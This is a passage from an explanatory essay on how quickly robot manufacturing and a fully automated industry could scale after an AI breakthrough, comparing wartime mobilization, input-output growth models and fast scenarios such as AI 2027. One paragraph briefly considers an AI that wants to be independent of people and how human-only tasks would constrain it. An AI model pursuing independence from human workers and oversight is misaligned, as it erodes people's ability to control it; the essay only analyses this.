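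Denain and Rivière use synthetic rubber to show how long a new industry can take to build. Even with huge amounts of government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. But some of that time was lost to indecision. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, who was in charge of federal lending. Officials had known for years that Japan might cut off supplies, but Jones doubted that the country needed a large stockpile, or any synthetic program beyond perhaps a few small experimental plants. Then Japan seized Southeast Asia in early 1942, and the United States lost 97% of its natural rubber.

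Once the country was committed, output of the main synthetic rubber rose from an estimated 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 in 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The physical scale-up therefore took less than four years. A robot boom could also start late, because the three years begin when people with money decide to build factories, which might be well after the robots are good enough.

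### How long it takes to build the factories

Past growth rates don't show which part of robot production would delay the rest, so Denain and Rivière also work out what an expansion would physically require. For a new factory, installing and testing precision equipment, developing the production process and training people usually matter more than the building.

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think building a plant in China would take about 6 to 9 months with unlimited money, compared with the more usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there is much quicker, at 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from combustion-engine vehicles to electric ones in 8 to 10 months.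 Tesla's converted line at Fremont reached several hundred humanoids a week within about three months, though that is a small fraction of its planned rate.

Converting a factory to a new product reduces output at first. Field explains that American mass production in the 1940s relied on machine tools built for a single purpose, so a factory that changed products had to shut down, scrap its old tools and install new ones. Output then stayed very low until workers and managers had learned the new job. Field calculates that US manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 because of these disruptions, even though many individual plants became much more efficient with practice.

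Plants also take time to move from trial production to full production. Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, produced 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, according to Army Air Forces records. A robot plant that opened nine months after a demand shock might likewise need another year or two to reach its intended rate.

### Twenty very large plants

Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space for 10 million humanoids a year, more than 600 times the 2025 output, from Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon. It covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the target is optimistic and that the plant will manage 60% of it. The sum then goes:

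6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

10 million robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building one such plant takes about 2,000 people, so building all 20 at once would take 40,000. Denain and Rivière estimate the number of operators from other industries. A battery plant needs about as many operators as builders, and a car plant two or three times as many, which gives a range of 40,000 to 120,000 operators.

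At the time of the estimate, Agility's plant was making only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the figure of 0.09 depends on output the plant had not reached. The estimate of floor space still looks sound, because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot and a humanoid is much smaller than a car.

The staffing estimate is shakier. Agility plans to employ 500 people at the plant. With the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need about 790,000 people, more than six times the top of the estimated range. Denain and Rivière mention that this method gives a higher number and expect economies of scale to bring it down.

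The difference is in how long a robot takes to assemble. If each operator works 2,000 hours a year, 120,000 operators could spend 24 hours on each robot and 40,000 could spend eight. At 6,000 robots a year, Agility's 500 employees would spend about 170 hours on each. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and nobody has shown that a factory can assemble one in a day of labor. Even so, 790,000 people would be a tiny share of the world's manufacturing workers, and most of the jobs need no advanced skills. Companies could train people while building the factories.

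Making ten million robots a year would take about 570 production lines like the one Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision have opened in China, all running day and night. That line finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes, after 24 stages of assembly and 77 inspections, according to Supercar Blondie's *China’s new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*. At that rate, it would make about 17,500 a year if it never stopped.

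### Output by the end of 2030

If the shock comes at the end of 2027, manufacturers will spend much of 2028 building factories. That leaves about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. Suppliers of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, would also have to expand at the same time. Allowing for both, Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rate of output that the world could reach by the end of 2030:

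| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million. Quadrupeds start from a larger base than humanoids and are simpler to make. Drone production could increase fastest because it doesn't need specialized factories. More than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusual luck and probably simple designs without dexterous hands.

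The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that came from past demand shocks, and they are more believable because they include the year lost to construction. But the lowest figures hardly depend on a shock. Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 with no sudden breakthrough, and the nine-month trend alone would reach 3.2 million. The case that mobilization would make a large difference therefore depends on the middle range of 5 to 10 million.

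These are annual rates of output at the end of 2030. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 3 million over the three years, factories would make about 3 million humanoids in total. If it grew to 10 million, they would make about 7.5 million, or fewer if most of the growth came late. Even 7.5 million is only about one for every 480 people in the world's workforce, so people would still be doing nearly all of the world's manual work three years after a breakthrough.

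### Wars and markets

Denain and Rivière are unsure whether wartime cases make their forecast too high or too low. The best reason to think it too high is that wartime governments could command whole industries. The US government took control of about 51 rubber plants around 1943, and ICIS describes companies and universities sharing patents under the rubber program. The Rubber Survey Committee also recommended nationwide gasoline rationing and a universal speed limit of 35 miles per hour to make tires last longer.

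The government also carried much of the financial risk. According to Crawford and Cook, contracts that covered the supplier's costs and added a fixed fee made up 47% of the value of the Army's supply contracts of $10 million or more. When the war ended in August 1945, the War Department canceled tens of thousands of contracts in one month, and the government then had to settle with the suppliers. A company considering 20 enormous robot plants would have no such protection if it borrowed money to build them and demand disappeared, so it might well build five first and see how they did.

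But making robots could be far more profitable than any wartime production. In a comment on the essay *How quickly could robots scale up*, its author suggests that profit margins might start at 90% to 99%. At 90%, a humanoid that costs $35,000 to make would sell for $350,000, and the profit would pay for nine more. The author still thinks incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War, and accepts that even then output did not grow tenfold a year for five years. American tank output grew tenfold only in 1941, from a base of 331 tanks.

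Private investment would have to grow a lot before it stopped being a limit. Investors put $4.3 billion into humanoid robotics in 2025, up from $0.7 billion in 2018, according to a Bank of America estimate in Fortune (2026). But 31 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 80% that an organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. *Questions by exmateriae* lists this forecast among those written to accompany Denain and Rivière's study. The project would be more than 100 times the size of the 2025 investment, though launching it would be easier than spending the money.

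The same forecasters are less optimistic about when robots will be good enough. Sixteen of them give August 2032 as the likely date for general-purpose robots to build a small house on their own. A robot that could do most manual work could presumably do that, so their forecast implies that the end of 2027 is too early for a breakthrough. Both estimates come from small groups, so a few new answers could move them. A later breakthrough would start from higher output. If humanoid makers were already producing a few million robots a year in 2032, the first three years of mobilization could add far more robots than in the 2027 scenario.

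A more serious problem for the forecast is that existing robot bodies may not be good enough. In a debate with Cotra, Lee shared Brooks's doubts about dexterity. If those doubts are justified, a software breakthrough would not be enough, and manufacturers would have to finish a better design before building it by the million. American industry also took longer to mass-produce some new designs during the war. Crawford and Cook note that heavy tanks did not reach volume production until 1945, too late for much use in combat, while factories had been building lighter models by the thousand since 1941.

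Denain and Rivière reply that early buyers in warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. They add that software has often made up for limited hardware, citing the high-precision tasks that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done with simple grippers. This is a good argument that manufacturers could sell a lot of robots with today's hands. But the forecast assumes robots that can do most manual work. If they can do only the easier part, there will be less demand for them and less reason to build factories at wartime speed.

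### Shipments in 2026

The scenario assumes that humanoid output will grow more slowly in 2026 and 2027 than it did before, but shipments in the first half of 2026 grew at roughly the earlier rate, doubling every six months. If output had doubled every nine months from 2025 onward, makers would have shipped fewer than 16,000 humanoids in that half-year, well below the lowest published count.

The assumed slowdown now looks cautious, though half a year of data is weak evidence. If output kept doubling every six months until the end of 2027, it would reach about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is two and a half times the scenario's starting point and about as many as the world's 2025 supply of reducers could support.

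## The self-reproduction view: an automated industry that doubles about once a year

The self-reproduction forecast begins later than the mobilization forecast, in which people build the robots. It starts once robots can do all the work in factories, mines, power plants and construction, including making more robots. From then on, growth depends on how fast the robots and all the other equipment can produce a second copy of themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that this would take roughly a year in a fully automated American economy, even with the production methods of 2017. The forecast rests mostly on calculations by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

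Economies don't grow this fast today because factories need workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. Doubling the number of factories would achieve little without people to staff the new ones. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robots, factory owners could manufacture workers too, and could put nearly all their output into expansion.

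Binder counts physical output, such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and doesn't convert it into GDP. If machines made everything, including more machines, prices would change so much that the conversion would mean little.

### How soon a factory or a robot pays for itself

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two quick estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). For manufacturing as a whole, they compared the sector's capital with its yearly value added, which is the value of what it sells minus what it buys from other industries:

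$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2 years.

Value added now pays wages, profits and taxes. If robots did the work and the owners reinvested all the value added, manufacturers could buy a second set of buildings and equipment in about two years. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be shorter, at 0.693 × 2.1 years, or about 17 months, because the first new machines would already be producing while the later ones were on order.

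For a single humanoid, they compared its cost with what it could earn:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months.

Davidson and Hadshar treat both figures as starting points and then adjust them. The manufacturing figure, for example, leaves out wear and the cost of the robots themselves. It is also based on the assumption that mines and power plants can expand as fast as the factories they supply.

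In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of technical posts behind the later essay, Binder calculates an even shorter payback time. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, for all 8,760 hours of the year, earns about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Binder assumes the robot works as well as a person and almost never stops, whereas the humanoid that takes four years to pay for itself works at half speed for 2,000 hours a year.

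Engineers had arrived at a doubling time of about a year long before this, by a different method. In a 1980 summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA team sketched a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", mine the lunar soil and build a copy of itself in a year. This is weak evidence about speed, since the year was a design target and nobody built any part of the factory. The team also expected to ship the parts that were hardest to make, such as microelectronics, from Earth.

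### Why a six-week payback does not double the fleet in six weeks

Even if a robot earns its own cost in six weeks, the fleet would not double that quickly. A tiny imaginary economy shows why.

Suppose there are only two goods, machines and robots, and every machine needs one robot to run it. In a year, one machine with its robot can make either half a machine or five robots. At that rate, they need only about ten weeks to make another robot.

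But the new robot has nothing to do until it has a machine of its own. To grow, the economy has to add robots and machines together, and each additional pair takes

1 ÷ 0.5 + 1 ÷ 5 = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 years

of work by an existing pair. The growth rate is therefore 1 ÷ 2.2, or 45% a year, and the fleet doubles in 0.693 × 2.2 ≈ 1.5 years. If the pair made nothing but robots, it would have six robots after a year and only one machine, so five of the robots would stand idle.

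Building the machines takes ten-elevenths of the work, so the price of robots has a limited effect on growth. If robots were free, each new pair would take 2 years of work and the economy would grow 50% a year. If robots cost ten times as much, a pair would take 4 years and growth would fall to 25% a year, doubling the economy every 2.8 years.

The six-week payback is still an incentive for the first buyers, because they already own machines and a robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker saves them the full $30 an hour. Once robots run all the existing machines, the next robot is worth only what it can earn on a new machine, which someone still has to build.

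### The input-output calculation

A real economy has thousands of goods, and making each one requires many others. Steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel and electronics, and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Input-output tables record these links. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The US government still publishes such tables, but they take years to compile, and the latest detailed set is for 2017.

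*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the 2017 table for 398 industries with official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, how fast they wear out and how fully plants use them. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The calculation then looks for a mix of industries in which every industry grows at the same rate *g* and the economy uses everything it makes. In symbols,

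*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* is what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is new capital, where *B* is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. Nothing is left over for households or exports. A standard theorem about matrices guarantees that one mix of industries gives the highest possible *g*. This maximum growth rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

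With only one industry, the equation reduces to *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *b*. The growth rate is the share of each dollar of output left after materials and wear, divided by the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. In the two-good economy, *A* and *D* were zero, so growth depended only on the capital needed.

Robots and computers don't appear in the tables as substitutes for workers, so Binder adds two industries to make them. The robot industry buys a mix of the inputs used to make machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, and needs as much plant as a car factory. Each $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. Data centers supply the computing, at about $425,000 for a server with eight AI chips, including its share of the building. Based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, Binder assumes that one server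 can replace 130 workers, so it would pay back its cost in under three weeks.

Binder also compares four levels of equipment use. "Current" is how plants ran in the official surveys. "Full production" means no machines are idle during the hours when a plant is already staffed. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last level is 168 hours a week without stops, which no real plant could manage. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate at each level, and each row adds one more cost to those already counted in the rows above.

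| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week | Doubling time at emergency level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
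| Ordinary saving | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

The doubling time depends more on how intensively the equipment runs than on most of the costs. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the emergency and 168-hour levels, because robots could service machines faster than people do. If everything were reinvested, the economy would double every 9 to 14 months, after accounting for lags. These lags average one month for equipment and six months for structures. This is fairly cautious, since materials arrive gradually over a project and an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of building.

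Robots and computing lower the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. They account for about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with 17% for machinery and nearly 20% for construction, so the real economy looks much like the two-good one in this respect.

They could still matter if they prove expensive. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not affect growth significantly, but in the technical posts such a rise cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power also span four orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten doesn't cover the whole range.

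### Starting from today's economy

To reach the maximum growth rate and double every year, the American economy, which mostly produces services and consumer goods, would first have to build up other industries. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%.

Binder therefore made a second model of how the shift might go, with 71 broader industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment where to invest, while households keep consuming at least as much as they do today. The model starts when AI and robots can already do all the work but hardly any robots exist.

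In Binder's model, machinery and metal production double within months, as American tank output did in 1941, because they start small and can draw resources from the rest of the economy. Energy can't grow that fast because it is already a large part of the economy, everything else needs it, and power plants take a lot of capital for what they produce. Energy output is probably the best single measure of the economy's size, and in the model it can't double in the first two years even if the planner invests as much as possible.

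The table gives the years until energy output doubles and, in brackets, until it quadruples, with plants at the emergency level.

| Largest share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (more than 10) |

Binder considers 4 to 5 years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The second takes about half as long, because by then the economy has most of the machinery and metal capacity it needs. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth, since the machinery and construction industries couldn't use the extra investment.

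Tearing down existing buildings and equipment wouldn't help much either. Binder tested a version in which the planner could scrap any of the roughly $50 trillion worth in the United States for parts, and it saved a few months at best. People are using most of those buildings and machines, and a large part of the total is housing, which is no use for making steel.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8. Since each robot does the work of about four people, 20 million would replace some 80 million full-time workers. These figures leave out construction lags, so a realistic path would run somewhat later. They are still close to the mobilization forecast, in which factories worldwide could build about 7.5 million humanoids in the three years after a breakthrough and reach an output of 10 million a year by the end of that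 period. The forecasts diverge after that because the robots in Binder's model also build the mines and power plants that the next generation of robots will need.

The boom could also start small. In a simpler calculation, Binder treats the automated industry as a separate economy that depends on investment from the ordinary economy until the two are the same size. Total output doubles in about five years if that investment is 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the automated economy grows exponentially whatever its initial size.

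All of these dates count from full automation, and the planner invests in the right industries from the first day. Real investors would hesitate, and early robot crews would have to learn how to build power plants. But companies would probably have started expanding robot and machinery production well before the last job could be automated, so the economy might begin from a better position than today's.

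### Oil, electricity and ore

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and present methods could recover about 1,500 billion more. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during construction. Making the stock five times larger would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than present methods could recover. An industry that doubles every year would reach that size a little over two years after it started.

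Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer. The objection to burning them is the damage to the climate, which someone could choose to ignore, so for coal in particular the limit is political rather than geological.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the emergency rate before lags would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, both at the costs expected for 2030. At 2023 costs, the rate with solar and batteries would be 0.37, a doubling time of 22 months.

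This makes the steps in Binder's main table look too favorable. The row for costlier mining and fuel is meant to cover the switch to a more expensive power supply, but it lowers the rate only to 0.70. If the rate is really 0.45, the same construction lags reduce it to about 0.40, so industry doubles in 21 months instead of 14. With an ordinary saving rate as well, doubling would take a little over three years.

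Even that may be too optimistic. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fossil energy, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines do. That is reasonable for trucks and excavators, but less so for furnaces, because burning gas already turns most of its energy into heat. Steel and cement plants, which use furnaces, would make up a large part of this economy.

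Ore is a smaller problem. Iron is so plentiful that even a tenfold larger economy would need only 1.4 times as much mining equipment per ton. Mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and would fall to roughly 0.15% if the economy grew tenfold. Each ton of copper would then take more than three times as much equipment as it does now. But metal mining is such a small part of industry that the extra equipment lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Aluminum can also replace copper in most wiring, although the wires have to be thicker.

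### Average factories and broad categories

The calculation assumes that every industry keeps using the average American methods of 2017, which managers chose for human workers paid human wages. This probably makes the estimate too low. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later estimates that methods better suited to robots would allow a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year.

A more worrying simplification is that the tables group different products together. The "electronics" industry includes both simple circuit boards and advanced sensors, and the equation treats a dollar of one as equivalent to a dollar of the other. If robots need a part that only a few specialized plants can make, the shortage doesn't show up. The tables have no row for humanoid hands or for the precision gears in a robot's joints, and the robot industry is represented by a blend of industries that make other things.

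Binder finds that coarser tables give lower growth rates for the United States, at 0.61 with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.54 with 45, which is mild evidence that lumping products together doesn't inflate the result. But even 398 categories are far too broad to isolate a single kind of gear or chip, so the comparison can't show whether such parts would hold production back. Answering that requires supply-chain data.

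The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy. The country imports much of its electronics, and the equation in effect treats those goods as if they could be made at home with the methods of existing US plants. In reality, the country would first have to build plants and develop skills it doesn't have. This is less of a problem if "the economy" means the whole industrial world. Binder also gets broadly comparable rates for the United States and 15 other rich countries, excluding the United Kingdom and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. That average comes from coarse tables with 45 industries, and finer tables would probably raise it to around 0.6.

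### How much people would consume

The highest rates require owners to reinvest everything, which no society does. Binder's last step uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. In this model, people save a little over half of what an automated economy could invest, which lowers the emergency rate from 0.59 to 0.32. Binder also gives a doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output. It is 20 months, between the table's results for emergency and nonstop operation.

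Half is far more than Americans save now, but they have never been offered a return this high. Competition between countries would also encourage saving. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its rival would find it hard to accept falling that far behind. However, people who expected a catastrophe would have less reason to save, and voters might prefer building houses to building steel mills.

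### Tasks that only people can do

Everything so far depends on robots and AI replacing all human labor in industry. Many economists doubt this will happen soon. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most developed version of their argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, like links in a chain. Strengthening one link helps only until another becomes the weakest.

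How much it helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. If machines became infinitely good at every task except a share *s*, and people did the same amount of work on that share as before, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ *s*)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. If people still have to do 5% of tasks, output rises by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. By the same formula, infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth.

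Binder replies that people would do more work on those tasks than before. If robots took over 19 tasks in 20, the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is more than four doublings, and Binder expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This is a good answer, and it is consistent with the economists' formula, in which a 20-fold increase in work on the remaining tasks would multiply the gain by another 20. But it only works if the displaced workers can do those tasks. A warehouse worker can't become an electrician in a month. If the last task is maintaining chip-making equipment, training could take years, so the 20-fold figure is better read as an upper limit in that case.

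Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, which reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. According to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth in the fastest case of a later version reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in under six years.

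These dates depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how quickly tasks had been automated in the past, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The past may also be a poor guide to general-purpose robots, which could take over many tasks at once. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when the robots arrive.

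The two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism. When Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every task, their model also produces explosive growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains won't come until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Binder's tables assume this has already happened, so they can't show how long it will take. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is.

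The weak-link argument is more convincing for the economy as a whole than for industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades are caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. A robot industry could double without most of these. Rewiring is the exception, and Brooks expects robot hands to be incapable of that kind of awkward manual repair for a long time.

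Binder's reply also applies less well to an AI that wants to be independent of people than to one that wants a large industry. If people still do one task in 20, industry could grow 20-fold and the AI would have far more robots. But it would need those people as much as ever, since production would stop if they refused to work.

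## The fastest estimates: a billion robots a year, or doublings in weeks

Some forecasters expect much faster growth than one doubling a year. Benjamin Todd and Daniel Kokotajlo start from the car industry, which already produces more machinery by weight each year than a billion humanoid robots would contain. Other estimates are based on how much faster small things reproduce than large ones, and suggest that industry could eventually double in weeks or even days.

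### Turning car plants into robot plants

In *How quickly could robots scale up* (2025), Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, assumes that robots can replace people in many physical jobs. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware, and Todd expects the total cost to fall below $1 an hour once production is large. At that price, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. If each robot lasts three years, that output would maintain a fleet of three billion, close to the size of the world's workforce.

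To see whether industry could make that many, Todd compares weights. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes that a converted industry would be half as efficient, in kilograms, at making robots:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg × 50% ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and guesses that the conversion could take less than five years.

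Newer production figures hardly change the result. Manufacturers made 96.4 million motor vehicles in 2025, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from OICA, the international carmakers' association. That would give about 900 million robots a year. The total includes trucks and buses. Eurometal's *Asia drives global car production growth* puts passenger cars alone at 78.7 million, which would give about 740 million robots.

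The estimate's weak point is that it converts cars to robots by weight, which implies that a plant could make nine robots in place of each car. A humanoid has dozens of powered joints, so nine of them have several hundred, each with its own motor, gearing and sensors. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, glass and seats, and the presses and paint lines that make car bodies would be little use for making joints. Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd's post on the forum LessWrong about the essay. Todd agreed that a factor of two for the extra processing was reasonable, which cuts the estimate to about 450 million.

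An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière assume that a factory would make 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, slightly below a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, all the world's vehicle factories would make about 87 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A well-designed plant might do better, but even the 0.09 figure is a projection.

Both calculations also assume that car production stops entirely. Todd replies that converting half the plants would only halve the number of robots, which is fair for an estimate meant to be right to within a factor of ten. Between 50 million and 450 million robots a year seems a better guess than a billion. Even 50 million is five times the top of the middle range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030.

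Companies can convert an assembly plant in less than a year, but the timing also depends on their suppliers. One reader of Todd's essay argued that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Large car factories rely on nearby suppliers for motors, pumps and seats, and a shortage of one kind of chip can stop the whole line. Todd's calculation counts the full weight of the car, including the suppliers' parts, so the suppliers would have to convert too. The same reader thought that humanoid robots had more in common with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which people largely build by hand, than with cars, and that mass production would take 20 years. That now looks too pessimistic, since makers shipped around 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, some of them priced at $13,500.

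If car plants can't convert, Todd expects the build-up to take much longer, about 17 years if output doubles every year. At 30% growth a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

Todd then guesses that superhuman AI could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. That would shorten the 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years, and the five-year conversion to between six months and two and a half years. Todd doesn't derive this factor, and its range affects the answer more than any other number in the essay.

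### A billion a year within a year of superhuman AI

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Todd on LessWrong with a faster estimate. Kokotajlo guessed that with people in charge, output might grow tenfold a year, as warplane production did early in the Second World War, reaching a billion robots a year in five years. Kokotajlo thought superhuman AI would be quicker because it would need less practice. It could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics and within a week produce an improved robot design and a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and bring output to a million a year. Kokotajlo expected output to reach a billion a year within about a year of superhuman AI, and found it easier to imagine this happening faster than slower.

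Kokotajlo compared two rocket companies to judge how much physical obstacles would slow such an AI. SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, although both face the same physics and share many suppliers. Kokotajlo assumed that a superhuman AI would be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk as Musk is ahead of typical competitors. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, which would shorten five years to one.

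The five-year figure is the weaker number because it requires output to grow tenfold a year. American fighter production grew only about 2.4-fold a year from 1940 to 1943, and at that rate robot output would take 13 years to go from 10,000 to a billion. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to a little over two and a half years. The rocket comparison also has a problem, because one company can outpace another by getting more out of shared suppliers, but a whole economy can't. Kokotajlo also says little about the second half of the year in his plan. To get from a million to a billion in six months, output would have to double every 18 days, and every supplier would have to keep up.

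### The robots in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has far fewer robots. In the version where the AI race continues, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the authorities waive most regulations. Companies convert existing factories, and displaced workers build new ones under the AI's detailed instructions. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

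The rate in *AI 2027* works out to 12 million robots a year, about one-eightieth of what Kokotajlo's LessWrong comment predicts for the same point. The scenario deserves more weight than the comment, since it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, while Kokotajlo called the comment's numbers "wild guesses". Twelve million is also close to the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière think human managers could reach three years after a breakthrough, though *AI 2027* gets there in one year.

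In the scenario, the zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and it grows faster because they can buy from the ordinary economy. If robot output doubled every year from 12 million, it would pass a billion in 2035. But growth in the scenario accelerates, and by early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. To reach a billion a year by the end of 2029, output would have to double every eight weeks.

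The one-year doubling time rests partly on the observation that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is poor evidence, because the factory mostly assembles parts that other factories made, and cars are much easier to make than car factories. But Binder's input-output calculation, which includes the suppliers, gives a similar doubling time.

To support the later speed-up, *AI 2027* cites plants and insects, some of which double in weeks. It also describes a hypothetical organism, such as an indigestible alga, that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Real algae can grow nearly that fast, but over much of the ocean they soon run short of nutrients such as iron and nitrogen. Being indigestible would protect the alga from being eaten, but it would still need those nutrients.

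### Machine shops at one-fifth scale

Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers, robots and AI, gets a doubling time of five weeks by shrinking the factory. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) describes an "Autofac", a 50 kg metal shed one meter on each side. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and the other tools of a metalworking shop, all about one-fifth of the usual size. An AI in a distant data center would run it. Given a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build a second Autofac in about a month.

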